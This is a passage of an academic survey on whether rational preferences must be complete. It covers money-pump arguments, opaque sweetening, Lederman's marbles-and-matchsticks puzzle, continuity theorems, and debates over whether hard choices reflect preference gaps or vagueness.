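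She may have no good reason to rely on these predictions. If refusing offer 1 is irrational, she can reach the later offers only by acting irrationally, and perhaps she shouldn't expect to choose rationally after that. Gustafsson therefore assumes only that she expects to choose rationally at points she can reach without an irrational choice. Offer 4 can't be such a point, because she would have had to accept offer 3. If offer 3 were one, refusing offer 1 could lead to law minus $2 or to music, and precaution would require her to accept offer 1 instead. That leaves offer 2. If she could reach it without an irrational choice, she would have to accept it, since going any further would be irrational, and refusing offer 1 would then mean paying $2 instead of $1. So she accepts offer 1 even on this weaker assumption.

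A dollar is a small loss, but if small changes in money don't close her gaps, the recruiter can string many such series together. She would then have to choose at the start between paying a large sum to make the recruiter go away and facing the whole sequence.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists ten premises. In plain terms, they are:

- Backward induction: a rational person takes her predicted later choices into account, at least at points she can reach without acting irrationally.
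- Unexploitability: she does not knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free.
- Weak insensitivity to souring: every gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options.
- Symmetry of souring sensitivity: if a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.
- The irrationality of single sourings: it is irrational to turn down an option and then choose a soured version of it, as in the simple pump.
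- Rational decomposition: if a sequence of choices is irrational and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person in fact does later.
- Decision-tree separability: what is rational at a choice point depends only on what she can still reach from it.
- Preferential invulnerability: preferences are irrational if, in some possible situation, they would force an otherwise rational person to act irrationally.
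- Possibility: someone could face the four offers.

Weak insensitivity is merely the stipulation that separates gaps from indifference, but symmetry is a substantive assumption. Gustafsson defends it by saying that if a comparison perplexes someone so much that making one option slightly worse doesn't settle it, making the other slightly worse shouldn't settle it either. There may be exceptions. A person might have a gap between living and never having existed, and it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson sets such cases aside because nobody faces them as options.

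Symmetry holds for the careers. With music fixed, the legal salaries at which she has a gap form a range with no lowest or highest salary, so some fee is always small enough that she would still have a gap after paying it. If her salary were near the bottom of the range, a dollar might be too much, and the recruiter would have to charge less. If even the smallest coin were too much, he could ask for a small chance of a dollar, though he would then make money only some of the time.

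Rational decomposition is more controversial. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a counterexample from Rabinowicz. Suppose an agent is torn between two complete rankings. One puts music first, then law, then law minus $1. The other puts law first, then law minus $1, then music. Giving up law for music makes sense on the first ranking, and giving up music for law minus $1 makes sense on the second. But together the trades take her from law to law minus $1, which is worse on both rankings. Rabinowicz concludes that neither trade has to be irrational, even though the sequence is.

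Gustafsson objects that someone who makes both trades isn't looking ahead. Rabinowicz suggested repairing the case by having her confidently but wrongly expect to keep music when she gives up law. That seems to meet the objection, since her first trade is then reasonable given what she believes. Gustafsson further replies that a ban on the sequence is useless if no single choice violates it. People act at particular moments, and the ban would not stop her from paying at any of them. He considers the natural response that the ban applies to the last choice, which completes the sequence. That would make the last choice irrational, which is compatible with rational decomposition but conflicts with separability, because the only thing wrong with that choice would be something she did earlier.

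### A policy for people with gaps

The best-known objection to the argument is to accept this conflict and reject separability. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) proposes that a person with gaps can follow a policy of never choosing an option if she prefers one she has already turned down. The paper is about whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, but anyone who can remember what she has turned down can follow the policy.

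In the simple pump, the policy lets her give up the law offer but then requires her to take music. In the longer series, it rules out law minus $2 once she has refused law minus $1, and music minus $1 once she has refused music, so she ends up with law or music and pays nothing. The policy only has to work at offer 4. If she would refuse music minus $1 there, then going past offer 3 leads to law, and refusing offer 1 can lead to law or to music without a fee. Neither is worse than law minus $1, and law is better. Precaution, the principle that had trapped her, then counts against paying.

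Thornley also proves that the policy never requires the agent to go against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what the offers will be, and she can use backward induction. Suppose she has turned down X, the policy forbids Y because she prefers X to Y, and only Z is left. The policy would make her go against a preference if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z. She would have foreseen that turning down X would leave only options she liked less, so she would have taken X.

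The proof does need foresight. If someone turns down $10 because she expects $20, and then finds that she can have only $5 or $3, the policy permits neither option. Thornley replies that such a loss needn't show any defect in her preferences, since we can blame it on her lack of information. This seems fair, because Gustafsson himself requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole plan in advance.

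### Whether past refusals are sunk costs

Gustafsson has answered a policy of this kind in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He calls it a familiar form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when your present options give you no reason to. He objects that once an option is gone, the fact that you could have had it "should not concern you", even if you remember turning it down. Nothing still available is better than the option the policy forbids, so you have no reason to rule that option out. The book makes the same point by calling the lost option a sunk cost.

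The comparison with sunk costs is less damaging than it looks. Someone who sits through a dull play because the ticket was expensive would rather be elsewhere, but lets past spending override that preference. The person at offer 4 has no preference between her options, so following her policy does not override one. She could rationally toss a coin, so it would be odd if she could not rationally consult her past instead.

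This shows that she may follow the policy, but Gustafsson's argument needs only the weaker claim that departing from it would not be irrational. Suppose a second person has the same preferences but never had a chance of music without a fee. She too must now choose between law and music minus $1, and since she has a gap between them, she may take music minus $1. According to separability, the same choice is rational for the person who has just turned music down, because the two can reach exactly the same outcomes. Hammond's consistency condition requires the same. A defender of gaps who thinks the policy is required therefore has to say that their different histories affect what is rational for them.

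She might try to keep separability by redescribing her options. She could say that music minus $1 after turning down music is a different and worse outcome than plain music minus $1, and that she prefers law to it. Gustafsson answers that if we allowed every such redescription, we could make any series of choices look consistent, and requirements of rationality would rule nothing out. He treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could fail to be indifferent between them, and he thinks that having passed up a free option doesn't make outcomes different in this way. Someone who rejects separability is unlikely to agree, since she already thinks that what she turned down can matter.

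Gustafsson also points out that avoiding money pumps can't be the only reason for the policy, because someone with gaps in her preferences could avoid them equally well by completing those preferences. That is true, but if the policy protects her as well as completeness would, the danger of paying for nothing is no reason to prefer completeness, even if being exploitable is a sign of irrationality. The choice between them then depends on separability. Someone who ranks everything can easily follow this principle, because she can always take the best of what is left. But someone with gaps who follows it loses the protection that remembering past offers would give her, so she has good reason to ask for an argument for separability that doesn't assume her preferences should be complete.

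## The view that gaps conflict with sound principles for gambles

Some arguments against preference gaps need only a single choice between gambles, not a series of offers like the recruiter's, so what a person has already turned down or will do next makes no difference. Several philosophers and economists start from principles that people with complete preferences can satisfy together, and show that a person with gaps must violate at least one of them.

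### A dollar in one of two boxes

The best-known case, opaque sweetening, comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). Adapted to the career example, the case begins with a coin toss that settles which of two closed boxes holds the law contract and which holds the music contract. Someone then puts a dollar in the right-hand box, and the person choosing may take either box without looking inside.

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
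|---|---|---|
| Heads | Law | Music plus $1 |
| Tails | Music | Law plus $1 |

It seems that she must take the right box. Both boxes give her an even chance of each career, and the right one adds a dollar to whichever career she gets. If there were only one box, which she could take with or without the dollar, her chances would be the same as they are here, and it would be silly to refuse the dollar. One gamble stochastically dominates another if we can pair off their equally likely outcomes so that the first gamble's outcome is never less preferred than its partner and is sometimes more preferred. Here we pair law plus $1 with law, and music plus $1 with music. Most decision theorists think that a rational person prefers the dominating gamble.

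But it also seems that she may take the left box. If the coin landed heads, her choice is between law and music plus $1, and if it landed tails, it is between music and law plus $1. She has no preference in either case. She knows she would have no preference if she could see inside the boxes, so it is odd to insist that she take the right box just because she can't.

Someone with complete and transitive preferences never faces this conflict. To lack a preference for the right box whether the coin lands heads or tails, she would have to rank law at least as high as music plus $1, and music at least as high as law plus $1. She would then prefer law to itself.

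Hare worked out a decision theory for each answer. Prospectism considers every coherent way of filling the gaps in her preferences, and permits any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. The right box has the higher expected utility on all of them, so she must take it. A review of Hare's *The Limits of Kindness* explains that deferentialism lets her adopt the attitude she would have if she knew all the facts. She may therefore take either box. Hare leaned towards prospectism.

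### The case for allowing either box

Bales and colleagues defend the permissive answer. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an act if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. Taking either box meets this condition. They accept that she must take the dollar when there is only one box, because she then prefers the result with the dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails. In their view, the two cases differ even though the chances are the same, so a gamble's possible outcomes and their probabilities don't settle whether she may choose it.

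They also reply to Hare's simplest argument, that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and there is no reason to take the left. In their counterexample, a charity puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left box and the charity has added a free suit to both boxes. The recipient would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than any other combination on offer, so he should take the left box, which gives him an even chance of getting both. But if he counted each item separately, he would find that both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has a dollar.

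This shows that we cannot always break outcomes into parts and count the parts as reasons. It doesn't affect the argument from stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes. The charity's right box does not stochastically dominate the left, because nothing in it is as good as the casual voucher with a suit.

Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism's verdict depends on the odds being exactly even. Suppose a die replaces the coin, and the law contract goes in the right box only on a six. Prospectism now permits her to take either box, although the right one still contains a dollar. They find this surprising, but it seems correct. The left box now gives her a 5/6 chance of law and the right box a 5/6 chance of music, so her choice is close to a direct choice between the careers, which a dollar doesn't settle.

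### A harder case for Competitiveness

Lederman (2023) raises a stronger objection to Competitiveness in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. Lederman's character Mira loves both marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and the same goes for matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. But she has a preference gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles.

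Suppose Mira must choose between two games that depend on the same coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The first game is worth nothing to her on average and the second is worth one marble, so she should choose the second. Yet on heads, the second game leaves her four matchsticks better off and two marbles worse off than the first, and she can't rank that trade. On tails, it leaves her four marbles better off and four matchsticks worse off, which is less attractive than the other trade she can't rank. Competitiveness therefore permits her to choose the first game.

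This counts heavily against the principle, since each game involves only one good and is easy to value on its own. Lederman shows that deferentialism would even permit Mira to turn down a coin toss that wins her a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails, which is stranger still. A defender of gaps therefore does better to accept stochastic dominance and take the right box. On that view, opaque sweetening doesn't threaten gaps, because defenders only have to give up a principle they already had reason to doubt.

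### Negative Dominance

Lederman's main puzzle is for people who have already accepted that answer. It uses a weaker principle than Competitiveness:

- Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one gamble to another, she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

This principle doesn't apply to Hare's boxes, because Mira prefers law plus $1 to law. Nor does it apply to people who enjoy gambling or are glad to have a coin decide for them. But for someone like Mira, who cares only about the prizes, it is hard to see where a preference between gambles could come from except from a preference between their prizes. If preferences are complete, the principle implies only that she does not prefer a gamble whose best outcome is no better than the other gamble's worst, which nobody disputes.

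Here (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, and (0, 0) means what Mira has now. Someone offers her a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). Its average is (1, 1), which she prefers to (0, 0), so it seems she should prefer the coin toss to (0, 0). But she does not prefer either of its outcomes to (0, 0), so Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer the coin toss.

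Lederman's first reaction was to blame the averaging. A coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) also averages (1, 1), and the average conceals the fact that Mira's gamble always pairs a gain in one good with a loss in the other. But the conflict returns if she averages only when a gamble's outcomes differ in just one good, which is more or less what it means to value each good steadily and be neutral about risk. Together with Independence, this weaker principle is enough:

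1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) averages (0, 0), and its outcomes differ only in matchsticks, so Mira is indifferent between it and what she has. The same is true of an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a gamble that gives all four of these outcomes an equal chance.
3. Now improve two of the outcomes, turning (−4, 0) into (−4, 4) and (0, −4) into (4, −4). She prefers the improved gamble to what she has.
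4. The improved gamble has two outcomes with a gain of four marbles, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), which average (−2, 4). It has two with a gain of four matchsticks, (4, −4) and (4, 0), which average (4, −2). By Independence, she is indifferent between this gamble and the coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).
5. So she prefers the coin toss to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves the general result that no agent who prefers more of each good and has gaps like Mira's can satisfy Independence, Negative Dominance and the averaging principle for a single good. This holds even if the agent can rank many other trades between the goods, as long as she can't rank two like Mira's. The conflict also arises for agents who dislike risk or care less about each extra marble, provided that each gamble over one good is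 worth some definite amount of that good to them.

### Giving up a principle for gambles

Someone who wants to keep the gaps can give up Negative Dominance. The multi-utility representation violates this principle, which is why the person choosing a career prefers a coin toss between law and music to teaching. Lederman is reluctant to accept this without an explanation. If the person choosing prefers neither law nor music to teaching, she must care about some feature of the gamble as a whole.

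Levi's rule offers one explanation of why a gamble between law and music beats teaching. The rule forbids teaching when all three are available. But it permits teaching when the only alternative is law, and when the only alternative is music. Lederman finds it implausible that someone must then reject teaching when both alternatives are available.

A defender of Independence can also appeal to repeated play. Suppose someone with Mira's tastes and a larger collection played the game a hundred times. She would end up with more marbles and more matchsticks as long as the coin landed heads between 34 and 66 times, which is over 99.9% likely. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the whole series, because some of its outcomes are plainly better than what she has, but it doesn't allow her to prefer any single round. The long series suggests that the average is relevant to her choice in a way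 that a comparison of the outcomes misses, though it doesn't prove that she should prefer one round.

The alternative is to give up Independence. Lederman constructs a theory in which an agent values a gamble at its average only if she can rank every pair of its outcomes. Such an agent treats the coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) as equal to (1, 1), but need not do so for the coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). The theory is consistent with both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance, but blocking the proof requires rejecting step 2 or step 4, and both steps fail in this theory.

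Some theorists already reject Independence because they think a rational person may give up some expected value for security. Their reason doesn't apply to Mira, who is neutral about risk and still has to violate the axiom. Lederman knows of no good explanation for why she should, and doesn't firmly favour either response. Giving up Negative Dominance seems to me a smaller loss than giving up Independence, judging by how many theories depend on Independence, but a person with complete preferences could keep both principles.

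### Two kinds of continuity

Independence causes a different problem for gaps when we combine it with assumptions about continuity. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, considered an agent who satisfies Independence and has at least one strict preference, and proved that any two of these conditions imply the third:

- Closure: for any lotteries p, q and r, the set of chances α for which the agent weakly prefers a lottery giving p with probability α, and q otherwise, to r includes its endpoints.
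- The Archimedean condition: if the agent prefers p to q, then for any r she also prefers some gamble between p and r to q.
- Completeness.

The career example shows why the first two rule out gaps. With music fixed, the person's gap ends at a legal salary of 15 units of money, and she prefers law at any higher salary. However small the chance of 20, she values a gamble between law at 20 units and law at 15 the same as law at some salary above 15, so she prefers the gamble to music. By closure, she must rank law at exactly 15 at least as high as music. If she were indifferent, any pay cut would make her prefer music, but she has a gap just below 15. So she must prefer law at 15. The Archimedean condition then requires her to prefer some gamble between law at 15 and law at 5 over music. But she values that gamble the same as law at a salary below 15, where she does not prefer law to music.

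In *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) extended Dubra's theorem from lotteries over a finite set of prizes to much more general settings. They also considered a weaker Archimedean condition, which applies only when r is worse than q. Together with Independence and closure, it still implies that if two options are unranked, no third option is preferred to both. That rules out most ordinary gaps, since someone torn between law and music can easily imagine a career she would prefer to either.

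McCarthy and Mikkola describe this as an impossibility result. Both continuity conditions exclude infinitely small differences in value. They are equivalent for complete preferences that satisfy Independence, so it is easy to accept both without noticing that they differ. McCarthy and Mikkola find them about equally plausible in the abstract. They mention that one could treat the result as a new argument for completeness or against Independence, but one could also just choose one of the two continuity conditions.

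Most theories of incomplete preferences adopt only one of the two conditions. The multi-utility theorem uses closure, and Bewley's model uses an Archimedean condition. Giving up the other is a small concession, because in the career example the conditions differ only at the edge of the gap. Under closure she prefers law at exactly 15 units, while under the Archimedean condition her preference begins just above 15. Few people have a firm view about which is right, so the result is weak evidence that rationality forbids gaps.

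### Two people and two lives

A related argument concerns value rather than preference. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against the view that two lives can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In a version of their example, a coin toss decides which of two people gets a life in law and which gets a life in music, where these lives are incomparable.

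| Person | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Law | Music | Law, slightly improved | Music |
| Second | Music | Law | Law | Music |

Both lotteries give the first person an even chance of each life, but the legal life is slightly better in Lottery 2, so Lottery 2 is better for that person. The second person's chances are the same in both. A principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good therefore implies that Lottery 2 is better overall. This principle extends the Pareto principle to lotteries. The Pareto principle says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

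But if the two lives are incomparable, no outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Lottery 1 always produces one lawyer and one musician, while Lottery 2 produces two lawyers or two musicians. Changing one person's life from law to music makes an outcome neither better nor worse, and slightly improving one legal life doesn't change that. The value version of Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.

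One might reply that it is better to have two lawyers, one with a slightly improved life, than a lawyer and a musician, because the first person is better off and the second is not worse off. Tarsney and colleagues point out that this kind of reasoning leads to a cycle. Let L+ and M+ be slightly improved lives in law and music, and list the first person's life first. Then each of these outcomes would be better than the next: (L+, L), (L, M+), (M+, M), (M, L+), and (L+, L) again.

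Someone who believes in incomparable lives could give up Personal Good, as the philosopher Ralf Bader would. Some egalitarians already reject it, because they would accept slightly worse prospects for everyone to guarantee that people end up equal, but their reason has nothing to do with incomparability. Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to give up Negative Dominance, on the grounds that what matters is how things go for each person and that overall value is only a summary. Gustafsson has proposed a theory of the value of populations that rejects Negative Dominance.

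They also suggest a weaker replacement, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. If law is at least as good as music, two lawyers with one improved life are better than a lawyer and a musician. If music is better than law, two musicians are better than a lawyer and a musician. Lottery 2 therefore meets this condition, even though neither of its outcomes is better on every way of completing the ranking.

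The original principles cannot both hold without exception even if every pair of lives is comparable. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under the first, each possible person who exists has a 2/3 chance of a good life, compared with 1/3 under the second. But the first lottery is certain to produce more bad lives than good ones, and the second is certain to do the opposite. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, while Negative Dominance, combined with the view that total welfare determines overall value, implies that it isn't. Since one of the principles must have exceptions even when all lives are comparable, having to give one up is a weaker objection to the view that some lives are incomparable.

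### From value to rational requirements

Even if this argument succeeds, it does not directly show that anyone must have complete preferences. Someone could lack a preference between lives that have a definite ranking. But the argument would undermine Raz's defence of gaps, which relies on some options being incomparable in value.

Lederman argues in the other direction that if betterness is incomplete, rationality does not require complete preferences. Suppose Mira knows that trading two matchsticks for four marbles would be neither better nor worse for her than keeping what she has, nor exactly as good, and that nothing else is at stake. If we told her to form a preference or become indifferent, she could reply that she already knows all there is to know about which option is better. It is hard to see what reason we could give her. So a requirement of completeness would depend partly on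 what is true about value, even though it seems to concern only how her attitudes fit together.

Lederman concludes that the marbles puzzle should make us only a little more confident that rationality requires complete preferences. The puzzle strongly supports that requirement only if it strongly supports the completeness of betterness, and he doubts that it does. What is good in a life is friendship or achievement, not an expected amount of them, so betterness among lives may be a different relation from betterness among gambles. He compares this to money. We can easily say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, even if there is no general answer about which of two casino bets is. Likewise, we may learn little about how lives compare from difficulties in ranking gambles over them.

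This reply defends the claim that some outcomes are incomparable, but it doesn't settle whether Mira may turn down the coin toss. If she keeps the gaps in her preferences, she must give up a principle that someone with complete preferences could keep, whichever answer she accepts.

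## The view that apparent gaps are vagueness or ignorance

Lederman's puzzle arises only if Mira definitely has no ranking of some trades between marbles and matchsticks. Some philosophers doubt that hard choices are like this. On their view, a person who can't decide between law and music still prefers one or is indifferent between them, so her preferences are complete. Either she doesn't know which of these is true, or there is no definite fact about which is.

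### Three explanations of one hesitation

In the numerical example, love of the work has a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and money has the remaining weight. A is the legal career with 10 units of money, A+ is the same career with 11, and B is music. There are three ways to understand the range of weights.

- Ignorance: one exact weight describes her preferences, and she doesn't know what it is. If it is 0.45, she prefers A to B, by 5.5 to 4.5, without realising it.
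- Indeterminacy: her attitudes exclude weights outside the range, but nothing about her picks out one inside it. There is no definite fact about whether she prefers A, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.
- A preference gap: she definitely prefers neither career and definitely isn't indifferent.

The last two views use the same range of weights but interpret it differently. If A ranks higher on some weights and B on others, a believer in gaps concludes that she does not rank A at least as high as B, while a believer in indeterminacy concludes only that it is unsettled whether she does. On a standard theory of vagueness called supervaluation, each weight is a "sharpening", or acceptable way of making her preferences precise, and a claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. "She prefers law" is true on some sharpenings and false on others.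 But on every sharpening she prefers law, prefers music or is indifferent, so completeness is definitely true even though none of the three possibilities definitely holds.

| Explanation | A and B | Effect of sweetening A to A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Ranked, but she doesn't know how | May have put law ahead without her knowing |
| Indeterminacy | Ranked, but no fact about how | No fact about whether it has put law ahead |
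| Gap | Unranked | Leaves the careers unranked |

Indeterminacy therefore blocks the small-improvement argument, as Gustafsson argued in 2013. The argument needs two claims to be true together, that she prefers neither A nor B and that she does not prefer A+ to B. The first is true only if love has a weight of exactly 0.5, but at that weight A+ scores 5.5 and B scores 5, so she prefers A+. No sharpening makes both claims true. She can say that she doesn't definitely prefer either career and doesn't definitely prefer A+ to B, but it follows only that she isn't definitely indifferent between A and B.

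Ignorance would block the argument too, but it explains her behaviour less well. If she thought every weight in the range equally likely, A+ would have an expected score of 5.5 and B a score of 5, so she should take A+. But a small raise typically doesn't settle a hard choice. She could be ignorant of the probabilities as well, but Chang's coffee and tea drinker, who has just tasted both, doesn't seem ignorant of anything relevant. Most of the debate has therefore been about indeterminacy.

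### Broome's collapsing argument

In 1997 Broome tried to show that vagueness leaves no room for gaps at all. He was writing about which options are better, not about preferences, but he meant the argument to apply to comparatives in general, including "redder than". He restates its main premise in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022):

- Collapsing principle: if X is definitely not more F than Y, but Y is not definitely not more F than X, then Y is definitely more F than X.

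The thought behind it is that Y has a better claim than X to be the more F of the two, and Broome finds it puzzling that this wouldn't be enough to make Y more F. To apply the principle to the careers, hold music fixed and raise the legal salary:

1. Suppose that over some range of salaries law is definitely neither better nor worse than music, and definitely not equally good.
2. The top of this range is presumably vague, so at some salaries just above it there is no definite fact about whether law is better.
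3. At those salaries music is definitely not better than law, since it definitely wasn't better when law paid less.
4. By the collapsing principle, law is then definitely better than music at those salaries, which contradicts step 2.

A range of definite gaps would therefore need sharp edges, with a single cent separating the last unranked salary from the first that makes law better. Few people believe in such edges. If there is no range of definite gaps, then at every salary in the unclear zone it is indeterminate which career is better.

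The collapsing principle faces apparent counterexamples. The philosopher Erik Carlson imagined two alarm clocks that differ only in that one is waterproof. If neither is likely to get wet, it may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes an alarm clock better, though it definitely doesn't make it worse. The principle implies that the waterproof clock is definitely better. Broome replied that it can't be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to value. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, points out that his own counterexample, the Balding Cavalier, escapes this reply. Two cavaliers are alike except that one definitely isn't bald and the other is a borderline case. Baldness definitely counts against a cavalier, so the second man is definitely not better. The principle then implies that the first is definitely better, even though only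 baldness could make the second man worse and it is indeterminate whether he is bald.

Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, goes further and argues that the principle is either false or empty, because it yields a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case. Broome now accepts one of Elson's counterexamples. Elson likes to take his holidays in large countries, but is indifferent among large countries and among countries that aren't large. France is a borderline case of a large country. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination for him than Ireland, which is true only if France is definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely a better destination than France, which is true only if France is definitely not large.

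Broome calls Elson's example highly contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases. But in *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) give a counterexample that uses an ordinary comparative, "heavier than". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that the statue is definitely heavier than the original bronze. But the statue is heavier only if the crown is already part of it. A defender might restrict the principle to cases where the vagueness is in the comparison rather than in the things compared, but this makes it much less appealing as a general truth.

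*A more plausible collapsing principle* (Herlitz and Andersson 2018) weakens the conclusion to the claim that Y is definitely at least as F as X. This fits the statue, which is definitely at least as heavy as the original bronze. The weaker principle would still exclude vague edges. If law at one salary in the vague zone were definitely at least as good as music, law at any higher salary would be definitely better, and so outside the vague zone. Broome sees no reason to accept the weaker principle once the original has failed. Rabinowicz doubts that vagueness rules out gaps, and shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows for incomparable values.

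### Whether one career can be nearly better

Broome's second argument doesn't need the principle. As the legal salary rises through the unclear zone, law seems to get closer to being better than music. Vagueness explains this, because law is better than music on about 22% of the range of weights when it pays 8 units of money, and on about 92% when it pays 14. If the careers are instead definitely unranked at both salaries, they seem to stand in exactly the same relation at both.

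Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, and a believer in gaps can easily answer it. She can also count the weights, and say that a person with 14 units on offer is close to preferring law but doesn't yet prefer it. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson makes a more modest case for the vagueness view, arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of hard choices without the collapsing principle. This argument makes vagueness a serious rival to gaps but doesn't rule gaps out.

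### Chang's replies

Chang thinks hard choices differ from borderline cases in two ways. The first, which she gives in *The Possibility of Parity*, is how they seem to the person facing them. With a borderline bald man, we are drawn both ways and would be content to call him bald or not. Someone comparing law and music seems instead to have grounds for denying that either is better. This is fairly weak evidence, because "neither is definitely better" is easy to confuse with "definitely neither is better", and introspection probably cannot tell us which a person has grounds to believe.

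Her second reply is that hard comparisons perplex us in a different way from vague cases. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. But if a person stipulates that law is better than music, she still has to work out how the careers compare. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder". Some defenders of vagueness attribute it to anxiety about high stakes. She answers with the example of a primary school teacher who can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, where tossing a coin wouldn't settle the question even though little depends on it.

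Defenders have also suggested that vagueness about value is special because stipulation can't fully resolve it. Chang replies that if stipulation can't resolve the vagueness, it is unclear what vagueness contributes to the explanation. But stipulation seems to leave questions open in other cases of vagueness too. A man may be on the borderline of being in love, and if he decides to call his feelings love, he still won't know whether to propose, because he has settled only how to use a word. Likewise, a woman who decides to say that she "prefers" law has not changed what she wants.

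### The argument from comparatives

Dorr and colleagues instead defend completeness by examining how comparatives work in ordinary language. They hold that if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them must be at least as F as the other. This principle, Comparability, covers everything from "taller" to "more beautiful". The opening condition excludes cases like the number five, which isn't as blue as anything, even itself.

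Their evidence comes from inferences that sound plainly valid:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better.
- Alex had no more fun than Sam, so Sam had as much fun as Alex or more.
- Taylor's paper is no less interesting than Kyle's, so it is at least as interesting.

If two papers could be incomparable, the first inference, from "Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better", could lead from a truth to a falsehood. Papers differ in many respects, so believers in incomparability would expect to find it among them. Yet the inference sounds valid, and Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is that it is valid. They accept that it may be vague which of two things is better. They assume only that every statement or its negation holds even when the words are vague, which some theories of vagueness deny.

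A believer in gaps could offer a different explanation, that "not as good as" takes for granted that the speaker can rank the two things. If so, saying that one of two incomparable careers isn't as good as the other would sound odd rather than true. Saying that music isn't as good as law does sound misleading when the speaker means only that the careers can't be ranked, but Comparability would also explain why.

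Dorr and colleagues give further arguments from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. In the career example, law at 7 units and law at 14 are both unranked against music. Suppose law at 14 is a good career and law at 7 isn't. If music is good, it must be better than law at 7, and if it isn't, law at 14 must be better than music. Neither ranking holds, so the line between good careers and the rest could never fall between those salaries, which is hard to believe.

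*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. Someone who believes in gaps has grounds to doubt the principle. Suppose a career counts as good if it scores at least 5 both when love is weighted at 0.4 and when it is weighted at 0.6. Law at 14 units scores 8.4 and 5.6, so it is good. Music scores 4 and 6, so it isn't. But law isn't better than music, because music scores higher on the second weighting.

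How far the argument from language applies to preferences depends on what a preference is. If preferring law to music is wanting it more, Comparability implies that everyone who wants both ranks them. Irrational people would rank them too, so completeness would no longer be a requirement that anyone could fail. The view that preferences are just choices has the same result. Dorr and colleagues also allow that theorists can give a comparative a technical meaning that violates Comparability. Logicians, for example, say that one claim is "at least as strong as" another when it entails it, and many pairs of claims are unranked in this sense. A decision theorist who defines preference as a considered verdict could likewise say that law and music are unranked.

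### What the diagnosis does to the case for transitivity

The choice between gaps and indeterminacy affects arguments for other axioms. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits gaps, but works if rationality requires complete preferences and allows them to be indeterminate.

A simple pump suggests why. Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but definitely doesn't prefer X to Z. Starting with Z, she pays a trader a small fee to swap it for Y and another to swap Y for X. To exploit her, the trader must get her back to Z. If her preferences are complete, she prefers Z to X or is indifferent between them. Even if it is indeterminate which, she will definitely prefer Z with a tiny bonus added, and the trader can offer a bonus that costs less than the fees. If she has a gap between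 X and Z, a tiny bonus may make no difference, and she can keep X. A defender of transitivity who allows gaps therefore needs either another argument or, as in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a separate pump against the gaps.

### Whether indeterminate preferences call for different choices

Offered only law and music, a person with indeterminate preferences may seem no different from one with a gap, since neither has a definite preference to follow. With more options, the two can differ. Maximality allows someone with gaps to choose the mediocre teaching career over both law and music. But at every weight, law or music scores at least 5, while teaching scores 4.5. Someone with indeterminate preferences therefore definitely prefers something else to teaching, though there may be no fact about whether it is law or music. A person with gaps who follows Levi's rule would also refuse to teach, so the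 difference depends partly on which rule she adopts.

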